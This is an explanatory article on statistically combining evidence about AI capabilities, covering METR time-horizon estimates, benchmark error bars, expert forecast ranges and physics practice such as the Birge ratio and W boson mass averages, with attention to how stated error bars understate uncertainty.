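# Combining Evidence about AI Capabilities without Understating Uncertainty

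## How estimates are combined and where false confidence enters

To judge how capable AI systems are, how quickly they improve or how dangerous they may become, analysts draw on trends in past systems, tests of current ones and expert judgement, and they often want to combine all of this evidence into one number. Other fields have faced the same task for much longer. Physicists combine measurements of one constant from several laboratories, and medical researchers combine clinical trials of one treatment, which they call meta-analysis. Both usually begin with a weighted average that gives the most weight to the sources with the smallest error bars.

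The error bar on such an average is never wider than the narrowest error bar among its inputs. This gain in precision is a major reason to combine sources, but it is real only under certain conditions. When those conditions fail, the combined estimate can be far more certain than the evidence allows. Forecasters also make the opposite mistake and publish ranges too wide to be very useful.

### Trends, test results and expert probabilities

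Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measure progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The researchers work out how long each task takes a human expert, run the AI system on the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

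Horizons have grown roughly exponentially from one generation of systems to the next, so the doubling time can sum up the trend. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

In the same update, METR estimated the horizon of a single system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Much of that width comes from the choice of tasks. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) wrote that only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, which often adds a factor of two of uncertainty in both directions. These tasks are no longer hard enough for newer systems, and METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model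 capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Some experts give the probability of an event. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, moved the likely date to 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Other experts give a range for a quantity. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, in *I underestimated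 AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered this forecast much too conservative.

### Targets, stated errors and coverage

Every estimate has an estimand, the exact quantity it is meant to measure. The growth rate of time horizons on METR's tasks, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, and the date when AIs outperform human researchers are three different estimands. An estimand can also change while keeping the same name. METR's January figure of 131 days for the doubling time since 2023 came from an enlarged set of 228 tasks; on the older set of 170, the doubling time was 165 days. METR thought the better tasks justified what it called a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

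An estimate y_i from source i usually comes with a standard error s_i, called the stated error here. METR obtains its errors by repeatedly redrawing task families, tasks and runs at random from those it already has, recalculating the result each time and measuring how much it varies. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from y_i − 1.96s_i to y_i + 1.96s_i, so a reader who has only the interval can calculate s_i from it.

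For doubling times and time horizons it makes sense to do this in natural logarithms, because these quantities vary more evenly by ratio than by difference. Cotra's lower figure is 9 hours below the median and the upper one is 16 hours above it, but as ratios the two gaps are nearly equal, at 1.6 and 1.7. On the logarithmic scale, METR's interval of 107 to 161 days implies a stated error of ln(161/107)/(2 × 1.96), or about 0.10, which is roughly 10% of the doubling time. Cotra's range gives about 0.58, with 0.84 replacing 1.96 because the 20th and 80th percentiles of a normal distribution lie 0.84 standard deviations from the middle. Medical statisticians also use logarithms for ratios. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical evidence, requires ratios to enter the calculation as natural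 logarithms.

A stated error has to be judged by its track record, because a single interval either contains the true value or misses it, which shows little. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and it should be 95% for intervals labelled 95%. Calibration is the equivalent for probabilities. It is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen, so about seven in ten of the events given a 70% probability should occur. A forecaster is overconfident if their intervals are too narrow or their probabilities are too extreme for their record. Understating the error by an amount that looks small can reduce coverage considerably. If the true error is twice the stated one, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

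### The weighted average

Suppose two sources give estimates y_1 and y_2, and an analyst wants the best average of them. Any average has the form a·y_1 + (1 − a)·y_2, where a is the share that goes to y_1. Choosing a requires three assumptions:

- Common target: both sources estimate the same true value.
- Complete stated errors: each estimate misses that value only by a random amount, zero on average, whose standard deviation is s_i.
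- Independent errors: the miss of one source carries no information about the miss of the other.

Given a common target and misses that average out to zero, the combined estimate is right on average whatever the value of a. The remaining question is which a makes it least variable. Independence means that the variances simply add, with no extra term for errors that move together, and completeness means that these variances are s_1² and s_2². The variance of the average is therefore

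V(a) = a²s_1² + (1 − a)²s_2².

The slope of the variance with respect to a, 2a·s_1² − 2(1 − a)·s_2², is zero when a = s_2²/(s_1² + s_2²), and this is the minimum because the curve opens upwards. If w_i = 1/s_i², then a = w_1/(w_1 + w_2), and the variance at the minimum is 1/(w_1 + w_2). The method is called inverse-variance weighting because it weights each source by one over its squared error. For example, two sources with stated errors of 0.10 and 0.20 have weights of 100 and 25, which are 80% and 20% of the total. Their weighted average has an error of 1/√125, or about 0.089.

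The argument extends to any number of sources, k. Let the shares be a_i, adding up to 1, so that the variance of the average is Σa_i²s_i². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large the square of a sum of products can be, gives

1 = (Σa_i)² = (Σ(a_i s_i)(1/s_i))² ≤ (Σa_i²s_i²)(Σ1/s_i²).

No choice of shares can therefore bring the variance below 1/Σw_i, and only one choice reaches that floor: shares proportional to w_i. The combined estimate and its standard error are

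ȳ = Σw_i y_i / Σw_i, with error 1/√Σw_i.

Statisticians call this the best linear unbiased estimate. "Linear" means that the estimate is a weighted sum of the inputs, "unbiased" that it is right on average, and "best" that no other linear unbiased estimate has a smaller variance. If the errors are also normally distributed, the average has a smaller variance than any other unbiased estimate, linear or not, as Domínguez Islas and Rice (2018) note in *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta-analysis*. Physicists tend to derive the formula differently. In *Combining parameter values or p-values*, Lyons and Chapon (2017) find the value x that minimises the sum of ((x − y_i)/s_i)², the squared distances from the estimates in units of their stated errors. This value is also ȳ.

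The formula for the average's error uses only the stated errors, not the estimates y_i. Lyons and Chapon illustrate this with two measurements, 0 ± 3 and z ± 3. The combined error is about 2 whether z is 1 or 7.

The formula leaves out the observed scatter among the estimates because it assumes that the stated errors are complete and independent and that all the estimates target the same quantity. Under those assumptions, the expected scatter is already determined, and the observed scatter adds no information about the precision of the average. But the observed scatter is also the most obvious evidence about whether the assumptions hold.

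### Five estimates of a doubling time

In an invented example, five sources estimate the doubling time of some measure of AI capability, each with an error on the logarithmic scale. The smallest error, 0.10, is about what METR's January interval implies.

| Source | Estimate (months) | Stated log error | Weight | Share of weight | Its own 95% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.10 | 100 | 39% | 3.3 to 4.9 |
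| B | 7 | 0.10 | 100 | 39% | 5.8 to 8.5 |
| C | 5 | 0.20 | 25 | 10% | 3.4 to 7.4 |
| D | 9 | 0.25 | 16 | 6% | 5.5 to 14.7 |
| E | 3 | 0.25 | 16 | 6% | 1.8 to 4.9 |

The weights add up to 257. The weighted average of the logarithms is 1.658, which corresponds to 5.25 months, and its error is 1/√257, or 0.062. The 95% interval therefore runs from 4.6 to 5.9 months.

That interval contains only C's estimate, and the average falls inside only C's interval, although all five intervals are labeled 95%. The intervals for A and B, which together hold 78% of the weight, do not overlap, and the average lies in the gap between them. If the three assumptions held, two sources with errors of 0.10 would differ by as much as 4 and 7 months only about once in 13,000 tries. At least one of the assumptions is therefore almost certainly wrong, yet the published result would be "5.3 months, give or take 13%".

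If A and B had disagreed more, reporting 2 months and 14, the average would still be 5.25 months and the interval 4.6 to 5.9, because 2 × 14 equals 4 × 7 and the two weights are equal. Adding an outlier can even narrow the interval. A sixth source that put the doubling time at one month, with an error of 0.25, would contradict nearly everything in the table, yet including it would narrow the interval to 4.2 to 5.4 months. This happens because every new source has a positive weight, which increases the sum of the weights and so reduces the combined error.

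A source that halves its stated error gets four times the weight, since 1/(s/2)² = 4/s². Suppose D revises its error from 0.25 to 0.125 and leaves its estimate at 9 months. D's weight rises from 16 to 64 and its share from 6% to 21%. The average moves to 5.7 months and the interval to 5.1 to 6.4. The added weight would be justified if D had quadrupled its data, but D would get the same weight if it had halved its stated error by leaving a source of error out of the calculation.

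Using logarithms here affects the result. With errors of about 10%, A's estimate in plain months is 4 ± 0.4 and B's is 7 ± 0.7. A has the smaller error only because its estimate is smaller, and the weighted average is 4.7 months, against 5.3 on the logarithmic scale. Lyons and Chapon give a deliberately absurd example. A detector counts 100 ± 10 cosmic rays in one week and 1 ± 1 in the next, and the weighted average is 2 ± 1. The stated error of a count is its square root, so a week that comes out low by chance also looks precise. Since the same detector ran for the same time in both weeks, the true errors are equal, and the sensible answer is 50.5 ± 5 per week. The weights should depend on each measurement's true accuracy, but the analyst has only an estimate of it.

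### What follows when an assumption is false

If the five doubling times have no common target, perhaps because they describe progress on different kinds of task, the formula still returns a number. Domínguez Islas and Rice show that this number estimates an average of the different true values, weighted by how precisely each source measured its own. That can be a reasonable summary, but it is seldom what a forecaster wants, because kinds of task that are easy to measure get more weight whether or not they matter for the question at hand, and the interval leaves out the differences between the true values. Imprecision in the stated errors also makes the weights slightly wrong, which biases the average when the true values differ but not when they are equal. Domínguez Islas and Rice found that this bias persists however large the studies become.

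Part of the precision of a combined estimate comes solely from assuming that the individual estimates measure the same quantity. Lyons and Chapon imagine an island on which one team estimates 10,000 ± 300 married men and another estimates 9,000 ± 900 married women. Adding the two gives 19,000 ± 950 married people. An analyst who assumes that the islanders are monogamous can treat both figures as estimates of the number of couples, and gets 19,800 ± 570 married people. This assumption reduces the error by 40% without any new data, but it biases the answer if some islanders have two spouses.

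Stated errors tend to be incomplete. In *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, van Aert and Jackson (2019) remark that statisticians rarely fit models with exactly known variances, because it is usually unrealistic to assume such knowledge. METR's time horizon analysis is a small example, since it treats the human working time for each task as exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals for the horizons widened by 14%.

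If every source understates its error by the same factor, the weights keep their proportions and the average is unaffected, but its interval is too narrow by that factor, and adding more sources does not fix this. If the factor differs between sources, the average can shift too. Suppose A's true error is 0.30, not the 0.10 listed in the table. Its weight should then be 11 instead of 100, and the average becomes 6.1 months, which is outside the original interval of 4.6 to 5.9.

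Errors that are not independent are harder to detect. If several sources rely on the same data or make the same mistake, averaging does not reduce the error they share, but the formula assumes it does. In the extreme case, five sources repeat one estimate with an error of 0.25. The formula gives the average an error of 0.25/√5, or 0.11, when the true figure is still 0.25, and the 95% interval contains the truth about 62% of the time. Different targets and understated errors tend to show up in the data, as in the gap between A and B, but five copies of one estimate agree perfectly and so give no sign of the problem.

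## What stated error bars leave out

Inverse-variance weighting gives more weight to sources with smaller stated errors, so it matters which kinds of error researchers count. Most count sampling error, which arises because their data contain only some of the possible tasks, people or runs. They can estimate it from the data, and it shrinks as the data grow.

Other errors do not shrink this way, and stated error bars seldom cover them. An instrument can be off on every item, as when an AI model that grades answers is too lenient. An analyst picks one curve or set of exclusions when another would have been just as reasonable. When an expert supplies a range, its width is itself a judgement.

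### Weights that ignore part of the error

Suppose each source has, besides its stated error s_i, an omitted error with standard deviation b. For simplicity b is the same for every source, and the omitted errors are independent. The true variance of y_i is then s_i² + b², but the analyst still uses the weights w_i = 1/s_i². With W for the sum of the weights, the true variance of the weighted average is

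Σw_i²(s_i² + b²)/W² = 1/W + b²Σw_i²/W².

The analyst reports only the first term, 1/W. The true variance exceeds it by the factor

1 + b²(Σw_i²/W).

The expression in brackets is an average of the weights in which larger weights count more. The understatement is therefore worst when the most heavily weighted sources have stated errors much smaller than b.

In the earlier example of five doubling times, the weights were 100, 100, 25, 16 and 16. If b is 0.25, the variance of the average is larger than stated by a factor of 6.1, and its true error is 0.155 instead of 0.062. 95% intervals based on the stated errors would then contain the true value only 57% of the time. The correct weights are 1/(s_i² + b²), which reduce the shares of A and B from 39% each to 26% each. With these weights, the error is 0.137 and the interval runs from 4.0 to 6.8 months, compared with 4.6 to 5.9 before. A plain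 average of the five logarithms, which ignores the stated errors, has an error of 0.141, so it is more accurate than the original weighted average.

The correct weight cannot exceed 1/b², which is 16 here, however small the stated error becomes. If A collects four times as much data and halves its stated error to 0.05, its naive weight rises from 100 to 400, but its correct weight rises only from 13.8 to 15.4.

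### Test scores

An AI system that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has a pass rate p of 0.8. The standard error of a pass rate on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 72% to 88%. As Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the formula treats the questions as independent draws from a much larger pool of similar ones. In 2024, developers rarely published even this error bar for question-and-answer tests.

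The interval also relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true pass rates. Even at 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. A system that gets 20 questions out of 20 right has a stated error of zero, which would give its result infinite weight in a combination. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all pass rates as equally likely. For 20 out of 20, both have a lower limit of about 84%.

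Error bars can understate uncertainty far more when questions come in groups than when there are few questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a system that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several questions at once. Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the variance for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is large when the two questions' scores tend to be high or low together. The correction raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so an analyst who used the uncorrected figure would have given the score about nine times its proper weight. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%.

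Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on coverage using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. Qiu gave a small mathematics model 100 problems at a time, either one from each of 100 templates or ten from each of ten. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with ten.

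A standard formula from survey sampling explains most of the loss. If each group has m questions whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is 10 and ρ is about 0.74, so the factor is about 7.7. The 100 problems therefore carry about as much information as 13 independent ones.

The interval is hard to repair from the test results alone when they contain few groups. When Qiu redrew whole templates at random, coverage reached only 85% with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from software repositories, the same approach had zero coverage when all 40 tasks came from one repository, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from just one. Estimating ρ from other questions or from earlier systems' results raised coverage to between 93% and 98%, but only for scores based on single attempts. When a problem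 counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage with ten templates was still 76%.

Hierarchical models give each group of questions its own pass rate and estimate how much those rates vary. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of this type had the right coverage for grouped questions at every test size. To use that model, the analyst has to know the groups. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) infers the groups from the similarity of the questions' wording, and finds that treating all questions as independent overstates the number of independent questions by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The inferred grouping is then a source of error. For one set of attacks on a small language model, the paper's method put the success rate between 24% and 28%, while a version that used human-labelled groups put it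 at 20%.

These corrections all concern which questions are in the test, but the wording of the questions and the choice of grader can also shift a score. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions with typos, stray spaces and paraphrases that left the correct answers unchanged. A single such change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. For some models, up to half of the variation between right and wrong answers came from these changes. This is an upper limit because each version was run only once, and some answers would have changed on a rerun with the same wording.

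Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that wording had a much smaller effect. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, four versions of the prompt gave scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. Messing varied the instructions and kept the questions intact, whereas Romanou and colleagues damaged the text itself, which may explain much of the difference. On a safety test graded by AI models, the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the score, more than any other factor, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. In Messing's safety and political ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so they should have been roughly two to three times as large.

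Adding more questions does not reduce this kind of error. Suppose the choice of grader adds an error of 2 points to a pass rate of 80%. With 100 questions, the sampling error is 4 points and the total error is 4.5, so the usual 95% interval still covers the true rate 92% of the time. With 10,000 questions, the sampling error falls to 0.4 points but the total error is still 2.0, and coverage drops to 30%. The larger test is more accurate, but its error bar is far more misleading. Inverse-variance weighting would give it 100 times the weight of the smaller test, when it should get about five times.

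The usual interval can also be too wide. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Someone who cares only about the fixed questions can ignore the uncertainty that comes from which questions were chosen. *New Report*, a summary from NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, shows that the usual interval is much too wide for accuracy on the fixed questions of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For the larger population, the usual interval is valid, but a hierarchical model that gives each question its own difficulty can produce a narrower one if its extra assumptions hold.

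### METR's time horizons

In its March 2026 note, METR sets out the logistic model behind its time horizons. The chance that an AI system completes a task that takes a human t hours is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by 2^β. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted curve crosses 50% at 12 hours and 80% at about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6 and each doubling of task length divides the odds by about 1.5.

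The roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and each system usually attempts each task eight times. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family. The interval comes from a bootstrap, the repeated redrawing of families, tasks and attempts described earlier.

This interval accounts for more sources of uncertainty than many others do, including which types of task happen to be in the set. It usually extends a factor of two in each direction, but Cotra reports a wider one for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is especially uncertain because no task in the set takes a human more than 30 hours.

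Every redraw, however, uses the same type of curve and the same human working times, and repeats any mistake in the fitting. Until early March, the procedure mistakenly penalized steep slopes, and removing the penalty cut recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested several other choices.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 h |
| Same slope for every AI system | a little over 8 h |
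| Public tasks excluded | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks excluded and noise corrected | 5 h 20 min |

The shape of the curve matters because AI systems sometimes fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a few seconds, so a handful of failures there makes a flatter curve fit better. With few long tasks to constrain it, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its performance was strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

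Reasonable alternative curves gave estimates for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. METR also checked how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for all systems predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours. That is some evidence that the published figure is too high.

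About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could train a system on them. Excluding them changed the horizon by 5% to 10% for most systems but cut it by 40% for Opus 4.6. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. If so, the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

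The human working times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where no human time is available, researchers estimate the length, and 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems.

To correct for this, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but the method is fragile, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder check, capping every task length at 8 hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task is long raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If human times were systematically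 off by as much as people usually differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times would hardly change, because all horizons would move together.

METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates within the published interval. Each change in the table does so on its own, but combining two of them brings the horizon down to the interval's lower limit. With the same two changes, two alternative curves give 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes, slightly below that limit. Even when an estimate stays inside the interval, the interval may be too narrow, because the omitted error should be added to the sampling error.

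By a rough calculation, the interval for Opus 4.6 should be about 22% wider on the logarithmic scale. The interval implies a stated error of about 0.64 on that scale, and a cut of 36% is a shift of 0.45. If 0.45 is a typical size for the omitted error, the total error is √(0.64² + 0.45²), or 0.78. This correction is smaller than those for some test scores, mainly because the stated interval was already so wide. The same omitted error would more than quadruple a stated error of 0.10.

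The upper limits have sometimes been too loose. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval up to 20 hours 25 minutes, although its researchers doubted that the true value was so high. The upper limit fell to about 12 hours when METR switched to a larger task set in January 2026. METR re-estimated 14 systems in that update, and the new figures were generally inside the old intervals. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of coverage because the two task sets share most of their tasks.

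In later work, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) further examines the assumption that human time measures difficulty for an AI, letting the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new curve also predicted held-out results better. In November, Kinniment and colleagues addressed the shortage of long tasks by adding some that take humans far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

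### Ranges that people give

The width of an expert's range depends on how well the expert judges their own ignorance, rather than on a sample of tasks. Some misjudgements can be caught before the outcome is known. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) gave readers about 30 questions. Half asked for the probability of an event, and the rest for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

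Ranges for one question are too narrow as a group if no single value lies inside as many of them as their stated coverage implies. No value lies inside more than three of the five 95% intervals for the doubling time, so their coverage is at most 60%, whatever the true value is. Ranges that overlap more can still be too narrow, since forecasters can all agree and all be wrong. Checking for this requires comparing the forecasts with outcomes. Carlini promised to email participants yearly from January 2026 to January 2030 about how their predictions had held up. Measuring the coverage of crowd forecasts requires the same kind of record.

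### Stated errors in physics, chemistry and economics

Physicists have a much longer record to check. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared historical measurements and recommended values with later, more accurate ones and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. In 1941, Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 ± 4 kilometres per second. The modern value is 299,792.458, which differs from his by about four times his stated error. Physicists had good formulas for random error, but they had to judge how large the remaining systematic errors might be. Henrion and Fischhoff compared these understated uncertainties with the overconfidence that psychologists find when people give ranges for unknown quantities.

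Metrologists, who study measurement, call the missing part dark uncertainty. Thompson and Ellison introduced the term in 2011 for cases in which laboratories measure the same material and their results differ by more than their stated uncertainties can explain. Dark uncertainty corresponds to b in the algebra above. Detecting it requires comparing results from different laboratories, and even that misses any part that all of them share.

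In economics and other fields that rely on observational data, a small standard error may partly reflect the analyst's choices. In *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research*, Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when researchers choose among methods that give different standard errors, and when significant results are easier to publish. A study can then look more precise without containing more information. Inverse-variance weighting gives such studies too much weight, and common corrections for publication bias fail because they also treat the reported precision as genuine. In some of their comparisons, an unweighted average did better than widely used corrections.

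Their own estimator, MAIVE, relies on sample size, which is harder to manipulate than a standard error. It fits a line that predicts the reported variance s_i² from 1/n_i, where n_i is the number of observations in study i, and uses the predicted variance in place of the reported one. A study that reports a small error because it has a lot of data keeps its advantage, but one whose error is small for its sample size loses most of it.

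For AI evaluations, this would help only if n_i counted independent observations. Otherwise, one hundred problems from ten templates would look as informative as one hundred problems from a hundred templates. Expert judgements have no sample size. Because the line is fitted to the reported variances, the predicted variances match them on average. If every source leaves out the same error, the predictions therefore leave it out too.

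## Widening the error bar when sources disagree

The error bar on a weighted average does not reflect how far the estimates disagree. The simplest correction is to widen it by the ratio of the observed scatter to the scatter that the stated errors predict.

### Q and the Birge ratio

The usual measure of disagreement, Q, adds up the squared distances of the estimates from their weighted average, in units of their stated errors:

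Q = Σw_i(y_i − ȳ)².

Suppose that all k sources have the same true value μ and that their stated errors are complete and independent. Each term w_i(y_i − μ)² is then 1 on average, and the k terms add up to about k. But μ is unknown, so Q measures distances from ȳ, which lies closer to the estimates than μ does. With W for the sum of the weights, the two sums are related by

Σw_i(y_i − μ)² = Q + W(ȳ − μ)².

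The variance of ȳ is 1/W, so the last term is also 1 on average. That leaves an average of k − 1 for Q, which statisticians call its degrees of freedom. If the errors are normally distributed, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with a standard deviation of √(2(k − 1)). For five sources, Q should be about 4, give or take 2.8.

In the earlier example of five doubling times, A contributes 7.4 to Q, B 8.3, C only 0.1, D 4.6 and E 5.0, for a total of 25.4. If the assumptions held, a value this high would occur about once in 24,000 tries.

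The Birge ratio, named after Raymond Birge, converts Q into a correction factor:

R = √(Q/(k − 1)).

Here R is √(25.4/4), or 2.5, so the stated errors would have to be 2.5 times as large to explain the scatter. Multiplying the average's error by R raises it from 0.062 to 0.157, and the 95% interval widens from 4.6–5.9 months to 3.9–7.1. The average stays at 5.25 months because each source has the same relative weight as before.

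After this correction, the overall size of the stated errors no longer matters. Suppose two sources have the same stated error s and their estimates differ by d. Their average has an error of s/√2, and R is d/(s√2). Multiplying the two gives a corrected error of d/2, which doesn't depend on s. So if all sources understate their errors by the same factor, multiplying by R corrects for it, apart from the random error in R itself.

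### The Particle Data Group's rule

The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics*, the standard reference for the properties of particles, has long used this correction. Physicists write χ² for Q and S for the scale factor. The procedure depends on the size of Q/(k − 1):

- If it is 1 or less, and the data have no known problems, the group leaves the error as it is.
- If it is above 1, "but not greatly so", the group multiplies the error of the average by S = √(Q/(k − 1)).
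- If it is very large, the group may decline to use the average, or may quote it with an educated guess for the error.

When the stated errors vary widely, the group calculates S only from sources whose stated error is below 3√k times the unscaled error of the average. Imprecise sources have little influence on the average, but they can contribute a lot to Q and so obscure how well the precise ones agree. In the example of five doubling times, the cutoff is 3 × √5 × 0.062, or 0.42. All five stated errors are below it, so S equals R.

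The width of the W boson, which is related to how quickly the particle decays, is a current example. *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (Fischer, Haller and colleagues, 2026) lists three measurements of it: 2.202 ± 0.047, 2.195 ± 0.083 and 2.046 ± 0.049 GeV. Physicists' error bars are usually one standard error, so these are 68% intervals. The weighted average is 2.14 ± 0.03 GeV, and Q is 5.9 on 2 degrees of freedom. The scale factor is 1.7, which raises the error to 0.05 GeV.

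The group gives no number for "very large", so whether to average the doubling times at all, given their ratio of 6.3, is a matter of judgement. Physicists have scaled the error when sources disagreed by more than this. *Strong Coupling Constant Determination from the new CTEQ-TEA Global QCD Analysis* (2025) combines values from three classes of experiment into 0.1184 ± 0.0004. Q/(k − 1) is about 22, so the scale factor of 4.7 increases the error to roughly 0.002.

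The group reasons that a large Q probably means at least one experiment has underestimated its error. Since nobody knows which, the group assumes that all of them did so by the same factor. *Combining real and virtual Higgs boson mass constraints* adds a historical argument for the rule: poor agreement has been much more common than chance would produce, and physicists have often traced major discrepancies to underestimated systematic errors.

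### The mass of the W boson

In 2022, the CDF experiment at the Tevatron, a collider near Chicago, measured the mass of the W boson as 80,433 ± 9 MeV. The Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, predicted 80,357 ± 6. The Particle Data Group's average of earlier results was 80,377 ± 12.

*Underestimating the uncertainty of aggregated results* (Costello and Watts, 2023) describes how the group calculated that average. It selected 10 of the 25 estimates it listed, merged those from the same research team to leave 8, and checked the scatter separately for each collider. Only the results from LEP, an older collider at CERN, scattered more than expected, with a ratio of 1.2. The scale factor therefore did little to widen the average's error bar, and CDF's result was 3.7 standard errors from the average and 6.8 from the theory.

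Costello and Watts thought the stated errors left out many small differences between experiments. They estimated an extra spread of 24 MeV from the 8 earlier results and added it to the error of every experiment. The average hardly changed, at 80,376 ± 16 MeV, but CDF's result was now only 1.7 standard errors from the average and 2.6 from the Standard Model's prediction. On this view, the apparent conflict with the Standard Model arose mostly because the error bars were too small.

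Part of CDF's error bar turned out to be too small. Experiments had relied on different descriptions of the proton's internal structure, and *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements* (2023) explains that physicists had to put the results on a common basis before comparing them. According to *Status of the W boson mass* (2025), this left CDF's value almost unchanged at 80,432 MeV but increased its error from 9 to 16 MeV. The gap between CDF's value and the theoretical prediction shrank from 7.2 to 4.6 standard errors, which is still large.

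Newer measurements then disagreed with CDF's. The CMS experiment at CERN measured 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV (*High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment*, 2024). The Particle Data Group's review of the W mass (2026) leaves CDF out and gives a world average of 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV from LEP and four other experiments. Q is 0.5 on 4 degrees of freedom without CDF, but when CDF is included, the probability of so much disagreement is 0.06%.

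The five remaining results have a standard deviation of only about 12 MeV. This counts against a general extra spread of 24 MeV and suggests a problem specific to CDF, although nobody has found one. CDF's earlier measurement, based on a fifth of the data, was about 80,400 ± 19 MeV after corrections. *Status of the W boson mass* puts the probability that CDF's two results are compatible at a few percent, with most of the difference coming from W bosons that decay to muons.

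A rough calculation that ignores correlations shows that if the group had kept CDF and scaled the error, the average would have been 80,376 ± 12 MeV with the six results entered separately. Merging the five that agree into one result first leaves the average unchanged but raises the error to 27 MeV, because the scale factor rises from 1.8 to 3.9. The scale factor depends on how an analyst groups the sources, although ordinary weighted averaging gives the same answer for any grouping. With either grouping, including CDF would have moved the average by about 14 MeV and widened the error bar.

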